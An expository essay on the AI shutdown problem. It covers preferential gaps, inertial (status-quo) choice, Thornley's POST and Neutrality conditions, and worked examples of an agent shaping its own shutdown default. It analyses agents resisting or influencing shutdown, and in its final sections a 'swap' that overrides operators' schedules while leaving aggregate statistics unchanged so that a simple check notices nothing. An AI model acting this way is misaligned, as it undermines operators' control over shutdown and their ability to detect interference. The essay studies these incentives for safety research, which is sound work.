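# Incentives for an inertial AI agent to shape its own shutdown default

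## An agent that keeps the shutdown schedule it is given

In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when people tell it to, does nothing to cause or prevent that order, and otherwise does its work well. The idea goes back to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. The three-part wording comes from Thornley (2024), *The shutdown problem*, where people give the order by pressing a button. The third requirement excludes a machine that never resists shutdown because it does nothing at all. But most goals go better for an agent that stays on, so an agent that is competent at nearly anything has a reason to avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with the example of fetching coffee, which an agent can't do once it has been shut down.

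Thornley makes the difficulty precise with a small model. The agent expects people to press the button with some probability *g*, and it can leave the button alone or interfere to lower or raise that probability. Thornley proves that, under a few innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will interfere to lower the probability, and an agent with the opposite preference will interfere to raise it. Another theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other.

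One approach is to build an agent that cares how well things go under whatever shutdown schedule (the time at which its operators will switch it off) it has, but has no preference about the schedule itself. Such an agent still needs a way to choose when it is offered different schedules. An inertial agent keeps the default, which is the schedule already in place, unless it strictly prefers another. This raises the question of whether an inertial agent, knowing that it will keep the default, has a reason to influence which schedule becomes the default.

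In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) keep Thornley's three requirements and meet them by ranking obedience to the shutdown instruction above any amount of success at the task. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that existing arguments show the problem to be hard in the cases that matter most, where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad also drops the requirement that the agent never cause the shutdown order, because an agent headed for disaster might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That requirement is worth considering for an agent with some influence over its schedule, because the agent could shorten the schedule as well as lengthen it.

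### Preferences with gaps in them

"Preference" is a technical word in this literature. Thornley starts from *weak preference*, which means ranking one option at least as high as another, and defines everything else from it:

- The agent **strictly prefers** X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- The agent is **indifferent** between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other.
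- The agent has a **preferential gap** between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

Indifference and a preferential gap both involve having no strict preference between two options, but they differ in what happens when one option gets slightly better or worse. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, illustrates this with a customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. The shop then adds chocolate chips, which the customer likes, to the mint. If the customer had been indifferent, they would now prefer the mint with chips to pistachio. But it is ordinary for a customer to prefer mint with chips to plain mint and still have no preference between mint with chips and pistachio, which is a sign of a preferential gap.

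Preferences with at least one gap are *incomplete*, and no scale of numbers can represent them in the usual way. The customer has no preference between pistachio and plain mint, or between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, so pistachio would need the same utility as each. But the customer strictly prefers mint chocolate chip to plain mint, so those two must have different utilities, and pistachio's can't equal both.

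Gaps matter for shutdown because small changes can destroy indifference. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one. If the long run becomes slightly more productive, the agent prefers it and gains a motive to resist shutdown, while a similar improvement to the short run gives it a motive to seek shutdown. Designers could never keep the two runs exactly balanced. A gap can survive such changes, so Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

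Thorstad restates POST with only the ban on preferences between trajectories of different lengths. An agent with no preferences at all would satisfy that version, so Thornley's other clause is needed to leave room for the agent to be useful.

Thornley points out that the ice cream comparison fails in one respect, because the customer's gap has limits and the gap in POST does not. Adding raisins to the mint would make Thornley, at least, prefer the pistachio, but no improvement to a long trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one.

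### Keeping the default

A lack of preference does not settle what the agent does. Thornley has POST agents choose at random between trajectories of different lengths. The inertial agent follows another rule, which takes a line or two to state. Let *A* be the set of available options and let *d*, a member of *A*, be the default:

- If no *x* in *A* satisfies *x* ≻ *d*, choose *d*.
- If some *x* in *A* does satisfy *x* ≻ *d*, choose one of the options strictly preferred to *d*, and never one that ranks strictly below another available option.

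The rule comes from work unrelated to AI. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Bewley set out to make rigorous the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley dropped the assumption that a decision-maker can rank every pair of options. But someone who cannot rank two options may still have to end up with one of them, so Bewley added an "inertia assumption", under which the decision-maker accepts an alternative to the status quo only if they prefer it.

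A person who turned down every alternative, including clearly better ones, would also satisfy the "only if" condition. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes Bewley's approach with the stronger "if and only if", and the two-line rule above follows that reading. The published version of Bewley's paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), presents three ways of making inertia precise and argues at length that inertia is rational.

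Economists were also interested because people do behave this way. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, about half the participants who could choose freely between two goods picked a particular one. When participants received that good first and could swap it for the other, around 90 percent kept it. In *Rational choice with status quo bias*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) set out to build a theory of rational choice that allows for this bias towards the current option and includes the standard theory as a special case.

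In one model from *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013), a person scores every option on several criteria. When there is a default, the person considers only options that score at least as high as the default on every criterion, and picks the one with the highest total score. If only the default qualifies, the person keeps it. For a finite set of options, the assumptions behind this model are equivalent to those behind the main result of their 2005 paper. The model also covers choices without a default, which Bewley's one-line assumption leaves out. In those cases, the person picks the option with the highest total score.

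John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, brought the rule into discussions of AI in *Why Subagents?* (2019) with the example of an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when it has pepperoni, and mushroom to pepperoni when it has mushroom. The agent never trades one for the other. Wentworth interprets "no preference" as a disposition to keep what one already has, and distinguishes it from indifference, where the agent would switch back and forth as long as it lost nothing by switching. He models the agent as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each blocks the trade that would take away its favored topping. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that do not run in a circle.

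Wentworth originally added that such an agent need not be wasting anything. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, withdrew that claim, arguing that the agent could do better by its own standards if it committed in advance to more complete preferences. That argument bears on whether an inertial agent stays inertial once it starts thinking ahead. The retraction did not change the definition of "no preference", and *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* applies it to shutdown, describing an agent that "will not give up either to gain the other."

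### Three schedules

A small example puts the preferences and the rule together. An agent makes something, it hardly matters what, and its operators will switch it off either after day 1 or after day 2. Three schedules are possible:

- **S3**: off after day 1, with an output of 3 units.
- **S4**: off after day 1, with an output of 4 units.
- **L5**: off after day 2, with a total output of 5 units.

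The agent satisfies POST and likes output, so it prefers S4 to S3, which has the same length, and has a preferential gap between L5 and each of the short schedules. The ice cream example has the same structure, with L5 as the pistachio, S3 as the plain mint and S4 as the mint with chips. The shutdown example is invented, but it uses Thornley's preferences and Bewley's rule.

Start with S3 as the default and let someone offer L5. The agent checks whether L5 ≻ S3. It finds a gap, so it keeps S3 and gives up the chance of two more units. Now start with L5 as the default and let someone offer S4. The agent checks whether S4 ≻ L5, finds a gap again, and keeps L5. The remaining cases work the same way:

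| Default | On offer | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | L5 | keeps S3 |
| S3 | S4 | switches to S4 |
| S3 | S4 and L5 | switches to S4 |
| S4 | S3 and L5 | keeps S4 |
| L5 | S3 and S4 | keeps L5 |

An agent that maximized total output would choose L5 in every row where it appears, but the inertial agent always keeps the default shutdown day. It increases its output when it can do so without changing that day. Raising the long schedule's output from 5 to 500 would not change its choices in the table, because under POST it has no preference between schedules of different lengths, however much their outputs differ.

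Wentworth's committee is another way to see this. Suppose one member counts only what the agent produces on a short schedule, and the other counts only what it produces on a long schedule. Their scores are (3, 0) for S3, (4, 0) for S4 and (0, 5) for L5. Moving from S3 to S4 raises the first member's score and leaves the second's unchanged, so it passes. The first member vetoes a move from S3 to L5 because its score would fall from 3 to 0, and the second vetoes a move from L5 to S4 because its score would fall from 5 to 0.

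The example treats shutdown times as certain, which is enough to show where the puzzle arises. Thornley argues that a capable agent would never be completely certain when it will be shut down, so it would really be choosing between probability distributions over lengths. Thornley also derives a further condition, Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

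### Before there is a default

The table covers the second of two stages, which begins once the default is in place. In the first stage, something sets the default, such as a developer's decision, a software setting, or perhaps an earlier action by the agent itself.

```
STAGE 1: default-setting             STAGE 2: choice

Which schedule will be        --->   A menu of schedules comes up.
the default d? Still open.           The agent keeps d unless
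                                     some x on the menu has x ≻ d.
```

The question is whether the agent would give anything up at stage 1 to change what it will keep at stage 2.

Suppose the operators are about to make S3 the default, and no better short schedule will come up later. The agent prefers ending with S4 to ending with S3, so it has a reason to want S4 as the default and would sacrifice up to one unit of output to get it. Cases like this raise little safety concern because the agent's shutdown time stays the same.

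The hard case is a change of length. Suppose again that S3 is set to become the default, and that the agent could give up one unit of output to make the long schedule the default instead. That would leave it with L4, a long schedule worth 4 units. The agent can foresee that it would then keep L4 at stage 2, even if someone offered S4, and that if it does nothing it will keep S3, even if someone offered L5. An output-maximizer would make the trade, since 4 is more than 3. The inertial agent has a gap between S3 and L4, and the rule for gaps is to keep the default, but at stage 1 the default is not yet settled. One could say that S3 already counts as the default because the agent gets it by doing nothing, or that there is no default yet and the rule does not apply. Thornley mentions this difficulty in a footnote as a drawback of status quo rules in general, since some sets of options have no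 obvious status quo.

Few authors treat this question directly. Masatlioglu and Ok assume the default is set from outside and study what people do once they have it. Their basic consistency axiom compares choices only between problems that share the same default, so by itself it doesn't limit how behavior may differ between defaults. Writers on shutdown have mostly asked whether an agent will interfere with its shutdown button, which in the example is a question about stage 2.

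Their models have different implications for stage 1. Wentworth insists that the pizza committee has no hidden preference between pepperoni and mushroom. If the same is true of schedules, the agent has no hidden preference behind the gap to act on before the default is fixed. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model it does have one, because a total score determines its choice when no default exists. Their paper is not about shutdown, but its formula is easy to apply here. With the committee's scores, the totals are 3 for S3, 4 for S4 and 5 for L5, so with no default the agent would pick the long schedule. Doubling the first member's scores changes the totals to 6, 8 and 5, so the agent would pick S4, yet every row of the table stays the same. Two agents could therefore behave identically at stage 2, each keeping whatever schedule it had, and still choose different schedules at stage 1.

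## The case that inertia leaves no reason to influence the default

Suppose the agent has no hidden total score, so its gap between short and long schedules is the same before a default exists as afterwards. One can then argue, working backwards from stage 2, that the agent has no reason to influence the default.

Whichever of S3 and L5 is the default, the agent will keep it when someone offers the other. An agent that can predict its own behavior knows this at stage 1, so it can treat making either one the default as ending up with it. Because it has a gap between those outcomes, it also has a gap between the acts that lead to them. The same goes for giving up one unit to get the long schedule, since that trade swaps S3 for L4 and the agent does not prefer L4 to S3. Adding S4 to the later menu makes no difference, because the agent would then move from S3 to S4, and it has a gap between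 S4 and L4 too.

An agent that knows it will never leave its default would have more reason to care what the default is only if it cared about its shutdown time. Similarly, someone who can't return a purchase has more reason to choose carefully only if they like one of the items better.

This way of reasoning is called backward induction, and it is one of the premises of Thornley's theorem about button-pressing. As Thorstad states the premise, the agent predicts which lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) it would choose or receive at the next step after each available action, and uses those predictions to evaluate the actions. Thorstad mentions that some authors reject backward induction as a rule for choices over time, but does not challenge it.

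The argument also relies on a borrowed premise, that the agent cares only about the lotteries that result from its acts and not about whether it has tampered with anything to bring them about. Thorstad challenges this premise, arguing that an agent that respects human wishes would mind defying a request to shut down. The challenge does not weaken the argument about defaults, because an agent that disliked going behind its operators' backs would have one more reason to leave the default alone.

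The argument also has a weak point: a gap between keeping a unit of output and giving it up for the long schedule means that the agent has no reason to give it up, but not that it has a reason to keep it. If doing nothing counts as the default at stage 1, inertia leads the agent to do nothing. Without that assumption, the argument so far would allow the agent to give up the unit for no reason.

### What a change of default would have to be worth

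An agent could rarely set its default with certainty. It might make the long schedule somewhat more likely by recommending it to its operators, or by editing a setting that they may overrule. Judging whether such a change has any value to the agent requires a way to rank lotteries when preferences have gaps. Under one such method, the unanimity test, the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when every utility function in a given set gives the first a higher expected utility.

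The unanimity test closely resembles *prospectism*, a theory by the philosopher Caspar Hare that Bales, Cohen and Handfield criticize in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Someone with gaps in their preferences could fill them in many coherent ways. Prospectism permits an act if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of these ways, so it forbids an act that does worse than some alternative on all of them. Bales and colleagues object that prospectism sometimes requires a particular choice even though, however the world turns out, the person has no preference between the results. If they are right, the unanimity test attributes too many preferences to the agent, and a corrected test would give it even fewer reasons to influence its default.

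For shutdown schedules the set of functions can be simple. Each one counts output and adds a bonus *k* to every long outcome:

```
u_k(short outcome) = output
u_k(long outcome)  = output + k        for every k from -K to K
```

A function with a positive *k* favors staying on, and one with a negative *k* favors an early shutdown. The number *K* measures how far apart they are. (Every function values a unit of output equally on both schedules, which is a simplification.)

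Now take any act that influences the default. Let *D* be the amount by which it raises the probability of the long schedule, with a negative *D* for an act that lowers it, and let *g* be the amount by which it raises expected output after subtracting its cost. Measured by the function with bonus *k*, the act improves things by *g* + *kD*. The function most opposed to the change has a bonus of *K* in the other direction, and by its measure the improvement is only *g* − *K*|*D*|. All the functions favor the act only if that is positive:

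**g > K|D|**

The bonus is an assumption of the example, and the condition follows from it and the unanimity test. This condition requires a gain in output that outweighs the strongest objection to the change in the agent's shutdown odds.

Suppose that *K* = 10 and the agent can raise the chance of a long default from 0 to 0.1, with S3 as the default otherwise. With *D* = 0.1, the gain has to exceed one unit. If the long schedule is L5, expected output rises from 3 to 3.2, a gain of only 0.2, so the agent has a gap and does not prefer the change even if it gives up no output to make it. If the long schedule produced 14 units, expected output would rise by 1.1, and the agent would give up as much as 0.1 units to make the change.

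So an agent with *K* = 10 does have reasons to influence its default when enough output is at stake. Its gap has limits, like that of the ice cream customer who would choose pistachio over mint with raisins. The agent also violates POST, because it prefers a long schedule with 14 units to a short one with 3.

Under POST, no amount of extra output makes the agent prefer a schedule of one length to a schedule of another, so the set must include functions with bonuses of every size, and *K* has no upper bound. This means no change that shifts the odds can qualify. Suppose the long schedule produces 500 units. Raising its chance from 0 to 0.1 increases expected output by 49.7, but the function with *k* = −498 still counts the change as a loss, since 49.7 − 49.8 = −0.1. If the long schedule produced more, a function with a more negative *k* would still count the change as a loss. The exception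 is an act with *D* = 0, which leaves the overall odds unchanged and needs only to raise expected output.

This result makes the agent much less useful. Suppose it could move from S3 to S4, and that operators who saw the better output would be one chance in a million more likely to extend its run. The gain is about one unit, but under the function with *k* = −2,000,000 the shift in odds counts as a loss of two units, so the agent no longer prefers S4 and stays with S3. With *K* = 10, the required gain would be only a hundred-thousandth of a unit, and the agent would switch. Almost anything a capable agent does will affect its shutdown odds a little, so an inertial agent with unbounded *K* would leave almost everything as it found it. A designer who relies on the unanimity test therefore has to choose between an agent that could try to influence its default when the gain is large and an agent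 that is close to useless.

### Thornley's route to a stronger answer

Thornley avoids that choice by extending POST to lotteries in another way. Two lotteries are *same-length* if they give a nonzero chance to exactly the same shutdown times, even if those chances differ. For example, a lottery with a 99 percent chance of shutdown after day 1 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown after day 2 is same-length with a lottery that reverses those chances. The extended condition, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries*, restricts the agent's preferences to same-length pairs.

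Thornley argues that the condition can be trained directly or derived from POST and some assumptions about competent agents. If two lotteries have no shutdown times in common, then under POST the agent has no preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other. Thornley assumes that an agent with no such preferences also has no preference between the lotteries.

Lotteries that share some shutdown times but not all are harder. One might expect an agent to prefer a certain S3 to a lottery that yields S2 two times in three and L5 otherwise, since it is better off in the first case and has no complaint in the second. Thornley shows where that leads with six options and three equally likely states of the world, given here in units of output:

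| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 | S3 | S3 |
| 2 | S2 | S2 | L5 |
| 3 | S1 | L4 | L4 |
| 4 | L3 | L3 | L3 |
| 5 | S5 | L2 | L2 |
| 6 | S4 | S4 | L1 |

When each option is compared with the one below it, the agent prefers the upper option's outcome in two of the three states and has a preferential gap between the outcomes in the third. Option 6 has the same advantage over option 1. An agent that preferred options on this basis would prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on down to 6, and then 6 to 1. Thornley assumes that competent agents do not have circular preferences, and that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would have them in clear cases like these. So the agent has no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. With more states, the proof also covers agents that require an advantage in more than two-thirds of cases before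 preferring an option.

Thornley argues that this still leaves the agent with many preferences, because a competent agent only ever faces same-length lotteries. If the agent gave zero probability to some shutdown time, no later evidence could raise that probability, and it would accept a bet that lost it everything if that time came up and gained it nothing otherwise. So it always gives some probability to every length. A choice between "leave S3 alone" and "make L4 the default" is therefore never between a certain short run and a certain long one.

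Thornley imagines an ice cream shop that gives away a free cone and spins a wheel to choose the flavor. The customer has no preference between any of the flavors, and the server offers to bias the wheel towards a flavor of the customer's choice for a dollar. Thornley claims that the customer would prefer not to pay, whether the lack of preference comes from indifference or from preferential gaps, and calls the general principle *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*. Training should also push agents towards this principle. If a user does not care which of two identical coffees a robot brings back, bribing the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely wastes the user's money, and a sensible training process would discourage it.

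Neutrality follows almost directly from the principle against costly shifts. Suppose that, of two same-length lotteries, the first is at least as good as the second given shutdown at any particular time, and better given shutdown at some time. The second lottery's only possible advantage is then its different odds of each length. The agent has no preference between lengths, so it does not value that difference, and moving to the second lottery would leave it worse off given shutdown at some time. By the principle, the agent strictly prefers the first.

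### Allow and Resist

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and recognizes that people want to shut it down. It can allow this, or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting. The table gives the total number of paperclips in each case, with its probability:

| Act | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
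| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 rather than 2 if it comes late, so the neutral agent strictly prefers to allow it.

Adding two units to every outcome turns this into a choice about defaults. If the agent leaves things alone, its default will be S3 with probability 0.9 and L5 with probability 0.1. By giving up one unit of output, it can reverse those odds and get S2 with probability 0.1 and L4 with probability 0.9. This raises expected output from 3.2 to 3.8, but the neutral agent still refuses because S3 is better than S2 and L5 is better than L4. The agent now has a positive reason to leave the default alone, which backward induction alone could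 not provide. When it was certain of the result, it had only a preferential gap between S3 and L4. It has a strict preference once both options give each length at least a small chance.

The unanimity test gives a different result. Moving from Allow to Resist raises expected output by 0.6 and the chance of a late shutdown by 0.8, so *g* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.8. Resist scores 0.6 higher when *k* = 0, but Allow scores 0.2 higher when *k* = −1. Because the functions rank the two options differently, the agent has a gap between them under POST.

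An inertial agent that uses the unanimity test would therefore allow shutdown if Allow were the default, which is what its designers want. But it would also keep Resist if that were the default. Suppose a careless engineer, or an earlier version of the agent, had set up a process that gave up one unit to protect the long schedule. The agent would never have started this process, but it would leave it running. If the same agent satisfied Neutrality, it would strictly prefer Allow and switch.

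The two approaches differ over a principle called Independence. It requires that an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y also prefers a coin flip between X and a third lottery Z to a coin flip between Y and Z. Preferences from the unanimity test obey it, because mixing in the same Z halves the difference between X and Y on every function without reversing it. Neutral agents violate it. In Thornley's example, X gives 1 unit with an early shutdown (probability 0.8) or 6 with a late one (0.2), and Y gives 1 with an early shutdown (0.2) or 5 with a late one (0.8). The neutral agent prefers X, which gives the same as Y if shutdown is early and more if it is late. Suppose Z gives a late shutdown with 1 unit for certain, and a coin flip mixes Z with X or with Y. Given a late shutdown, the mixture with X averages about 1.8 units and the mixture with Y about 2.8, so the agent now prefers the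 mixture with Y. It can therefore favor an act before a coin lands that it would reject afterwards, which complicates any claim that neutral agents never benefit from planning ahead.

Neutrality also resembles the familiar mistake of ignoring how a choice changes the odds of each outcome. Bales and colleagues describe a fatalist who hears an air-raid siren and reasons that, whether they die or survive, they would rather skip the uncomfortable shelter, so they should stay outside. This ignores that sheltering makes survival more likely. Thorstad makes the same complaint about neutral agents, comparing them to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they would be better off with the money whether or not they are jailed.

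Thornley answers this kind of objection with a case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character wants $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely, and the owner would rather have an intact windshield than the $10. The paperclip agent does not prefer 2 paperclips and a late shutdown to 1 paperclip and an early one, so it gains nothing it values by making a late shutdown more likely. The reply works as a description of what such an agent would do, but Thorstad also questions whether anyone should want one. In a simple grid game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, a neutral agent is no keener to press it when the extra time would bring more coins, so there is no limit to how many it might forgo. That is a good reason to hesitate before building neutral agents, but it assumes that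 they would pass up profitable chances to extend their runs, which is what the case for "no" needs.

Whether training can produce such agents is a separate question. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reports that training for neutrality cut the average probability that language models would pay to influence their shutdown by about half. The probability fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model, so the trained models still paid fairly often.

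### Influence that comes cheap

Neutrality stops the agent from sacrificing anything to shift the odds of shutdown, so it protects against influence only when influence requires a sacrifice. Thornley calls the required condition *Resisting Shutdown is Costly*. For every available way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every shutdown time and better for some. The agent then prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it, and it will not resist if it never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. Thornley first hypothesized that something very similar holds in all cases, while the later paper claims "almost always". In both, the reason is that resisting uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

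One exception is accidental influence. Thornley imagines that the paperclip agent builds a factory in the most convenient spot, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. The agent used no resources to block the button, so it could not have made more paperclips by leaving it clear. A default could change in the same way. Suppose the agent can pick a faster software setup, which happens to come with a long schedule. Before the switch it faces S3 with probability 0.9 and L5 with probability 0.1. Afterwards it faces S4 with probability 0.1 and L6 with probability 0.9. The neutral agent strictly prefers the faster setup because it gains a unit whichever schedule it gets, and the large shift towards a long run does not affect its preference. Under the unanimity test with unbounded *K*, the agent has a gap and keeps its current setup.

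Thornley's answer is that an agent like this is not trying to stay on. If the button were somewhere else, the agent would leave it alone, so people can install several separate ways of shutting it down and rely on the agent not happening to block them all. This is less reassuring for defaults than for buttons, because a schedule is often a single setting, and extra copies of it don't help if the faster setup overwrites them all. People would have to keep the schedule separate from anything the agent adjusts as it works.

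The agent can also shorten its own run without aiming to. In another of Thornley's cases, an agent that earns money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 percent to 99 percent, and so will probably cost the user a further $100. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more than working whether the shutdown is early or late. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but points out that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

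The agent might also build other agents to help with its work, and these might resist shutdown or alter schedules on its behalf. Thornley expects that it would usually copy itself, since copying is easy, and that the copies would be neutral too. Making a capable helper that is not neutral would probably require a new training process, which people would be more likely to notice.

A less obvious exception arises when the agent learns something from its own success. Suppose that resisting and then surviving would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips on the second day. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips if shutdown is early and 10 if it is late, while allowing yields 1 and 3. Neither act is better in both cases, so Neutrality no longer settles the choice. An inertial agent with no further preferences would keep whichever act was the default. But Thornley wants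 agents that can make long-term investments, so he adds a stronger condition, under which the agent adds up its results across shutdown times while ignoring how likely each time is. If a paperclip counts equally in both cases, resisting totals 10 and allowing totals 4, so the agent resists.

Thornley has several replies. Surviving after *allowing* shutdown would also be good news, since it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent carry on. Thornley expects this to matter more to most agents, though that is a guess about what future agents will be unsure of. A better reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt at resistance would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one. The agent would therefore prefer the feeble attempt, which in Thornley's version raises its chance of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. The effect should also fade as the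 agent learns how powerful it is, while the disadvantages of resisting remain.

Suppose the agent could reverse the odds of S3 and L5, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, without giving up any output. Its results for each shutdown time would not change, so Neutrality gives it no preference. An inertial agent would still leave the odds alone if doing nothing leaves them unchanged. A very small loss is enough to create a strict preference. If reversing the odds lowered output by a thousandth of a unit on either schedule, the neutral agent would refuse, however far the odds would move. Thornley suggests that people can create such a disadvantage by training agents to dislike resisting shutdown or by pledging to stop trading with agents that resist. Even "a weak and patchy aversion" would make resistance somewhat worse for the agent.

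Thornley's claim that influence nearly always requires giving something up is more convincing for resisting shutdown than for setting a default. Blocking a button or hiding from operators takes effort that the agent could have put into its work. But an agent that fills in its own configuration file has to enter some number of days, and typing 2 takes no more effort than typing 1. Neither entry reduces its output, so Neutrality gives it no reason to prefer one. If the field starts out blank, there is also no existing entry for inertia to preserve.

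## The case that foresight gives the agent a reason

The unanimity test still allows one kind of interference, a change of default that raises output without altering the overall odds of each shutdown time. No such change exists when the agent can influence only one default, because replacing S3 with L5 always makes a long run more likely. But an agent that looks ahead to several defaults can lengthen one run and shorten another, and an argument by Wentworth and Lorell suggests that it would want to.

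### The pizza contract

The argument in *Why Not Subagents?* began as Nate Soares's objection to Wentworth's committee model, in which members could only accept or veto trades. Soares pointed out that they could also make contracts with one another. Wentworth returned to the objection over a year later, when Thornley proposed incomplete preferences as a way around the shutdown problem.

In the post, Wentworth and Lorell have to share a pizza. They start with cheese and receive three offers, each to exchange whatever they have for a pizza with a randomly chosen topping. They accept only if both of them prefer the new pizza. Their utilities are:

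| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because Wentworth vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy and Lorell vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They can fix this by signing a contract before any offers arrive, in which each gives up that veto in exchange for the other doing the same. Their joint ranking is then complete, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

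This deal could be bad for Lorell. If chances to trade anchovy for pepperoni come up much more often than chances to trade mushroom for anchovy, Lorell loses a lot of anchovy and gets little back. So when they sign, Wentworth and Lorell use a random draw to decide whether each of them gives up the veto, and they set the probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni pizzas, which suits them both.

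The post gives no figures for this step, but they can be worked out if every offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. Without a contract, the pair ends up with mushroom 10.4 percent of the time, anchovy 16.8 percent and pepperoni 23.2 percent. If Wentworth always gives up the veto and Lorell does so with probability 7/9, anchovy stays at 16.8 percent, mushroom falls to 5.6 percent and pepperoni rises to 28 percent.

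Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Accepting more trades into the third option makes it more frequent and accepting more trades out makes it less frequent, so some pair of acceptance probabilities leaves its frequency unchanged. They conclude that such a system has an incentive to fill its gaps by committing in advance to trades it would otherwise refuse, and that it stops changing only when it behaves like an ordinary utility maximizer. Their heading for the implications for AI alignment, "So much for that idea…", suggests they think the argument counts against relying on such gaps. They offer it as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof.

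*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* replaces the pizzas with a shutdown button. In outcomes A1 and A2 the button stays unpressed, and A2 is better than A1. In outcome B1 someone presses it. The agent has a gap between B1 and each of the others, so it would refuse to trade A1 for B1 or B1 for A2. But it could commit in advance to accepting both trades with suitable probabilities. The button would then be pressed as often as before, and some A1 outcomes would become A2 outcomes. The agent prefers this result, and achieves it by causing button presses in some cases and preventing them in others. Wentworth calls this closing of gaps "trammelling", a term he took from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023).

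### Two machines

S3, S4 and L5 have the structure the trick requires, because the agent prefers S4 to S3 and has a gap between L5 and each of the other two. Neither of Wentworth's posts deals with defaults. The application below combines the trick with the unanimity test.

Suppose the agent will work on either an old machine or a new one, with equal probability, and does not yet know which. On the old machine, a one-day run produces 3 units. On the new machine, it produces 4. A two-day run produces 5 units on either. The operators plan to make the short schedule the default on the old machine and the long schedule the default on the new one. The agent can leave this plan alone, or it can arrange the opposite:

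| | Operators' plan | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Default on the old machine | S3 | L5 |
| Default on the new machine | L5 | S4 |
| Chance of a long run | ½ | ½ |
| Average output of short runs | 3 | 4 |
| Average output of long runs | 5 | 5 |
| Score with bonus *k* for a long run | 4 + *k*/2 | 4.5 + *k*/2 |

The swap scores half a unit higher under every utility function, whatever its *k*, because the chance of a long run is the same in both columns and the bonus cancels out. An agent that satisfies POST would not trade S3 for a long run worth 500 units, but it strictly prefers the swap.

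The agent gains by moving the long run to the old machine, where a second day adds two units instead of the one it adds on the new machine. The operators chose the schedules for their own reasons, and unless those reasons happen to match the agent's measure of output, some rearrangement will probably do better by that measure. The example requires that S4 be impossible on the old machine. Otherwise the agent could improve S3 to S4 there, keep L5 on the new machine, and get the same gain without changing anyone's choice of length.

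Inertia makes the plan easier to carry out. The parties to the pizza contract need something to hold them to it, because each may later want the veto back. The agent doesn't, because it will keep L5 once that is the default on the old machine and S4 once that is the default on the new one. Backward induction supported leaving a single default alone, but here it supports the swap, because the agent can predict that it will stick with whatever it has arranged.

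The swap still harms the operators. Suppose they limited the old machine to one day because it overheats, and gave the new one two days because they wanted to test it. After the swap, the old machine runs for a second day and overheats, and the new one stops before the test is finished. Half of all runs are still long, so someone who checked only how often the agent runs for two days would notice nothing wrong. A reader of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* asked why trammelling matters if the button is just as likely to be pressed. Another replied that people want to choose *whether* to press it. Pressing the button when they don't want it pressed is bad, blocking it when they do is also bad, and equal amounts of each don't cancel out.

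### What the swap depends on

The agent has to be able to move defaults in both directions. If it could only lengthen runs, its best option would be to make L5 the default on both machines. That would raise average output from 4 to 5, but also raise the chance of a long run from one half to one, so the score under a function with *k* = −4 would fall from 2 to 1.

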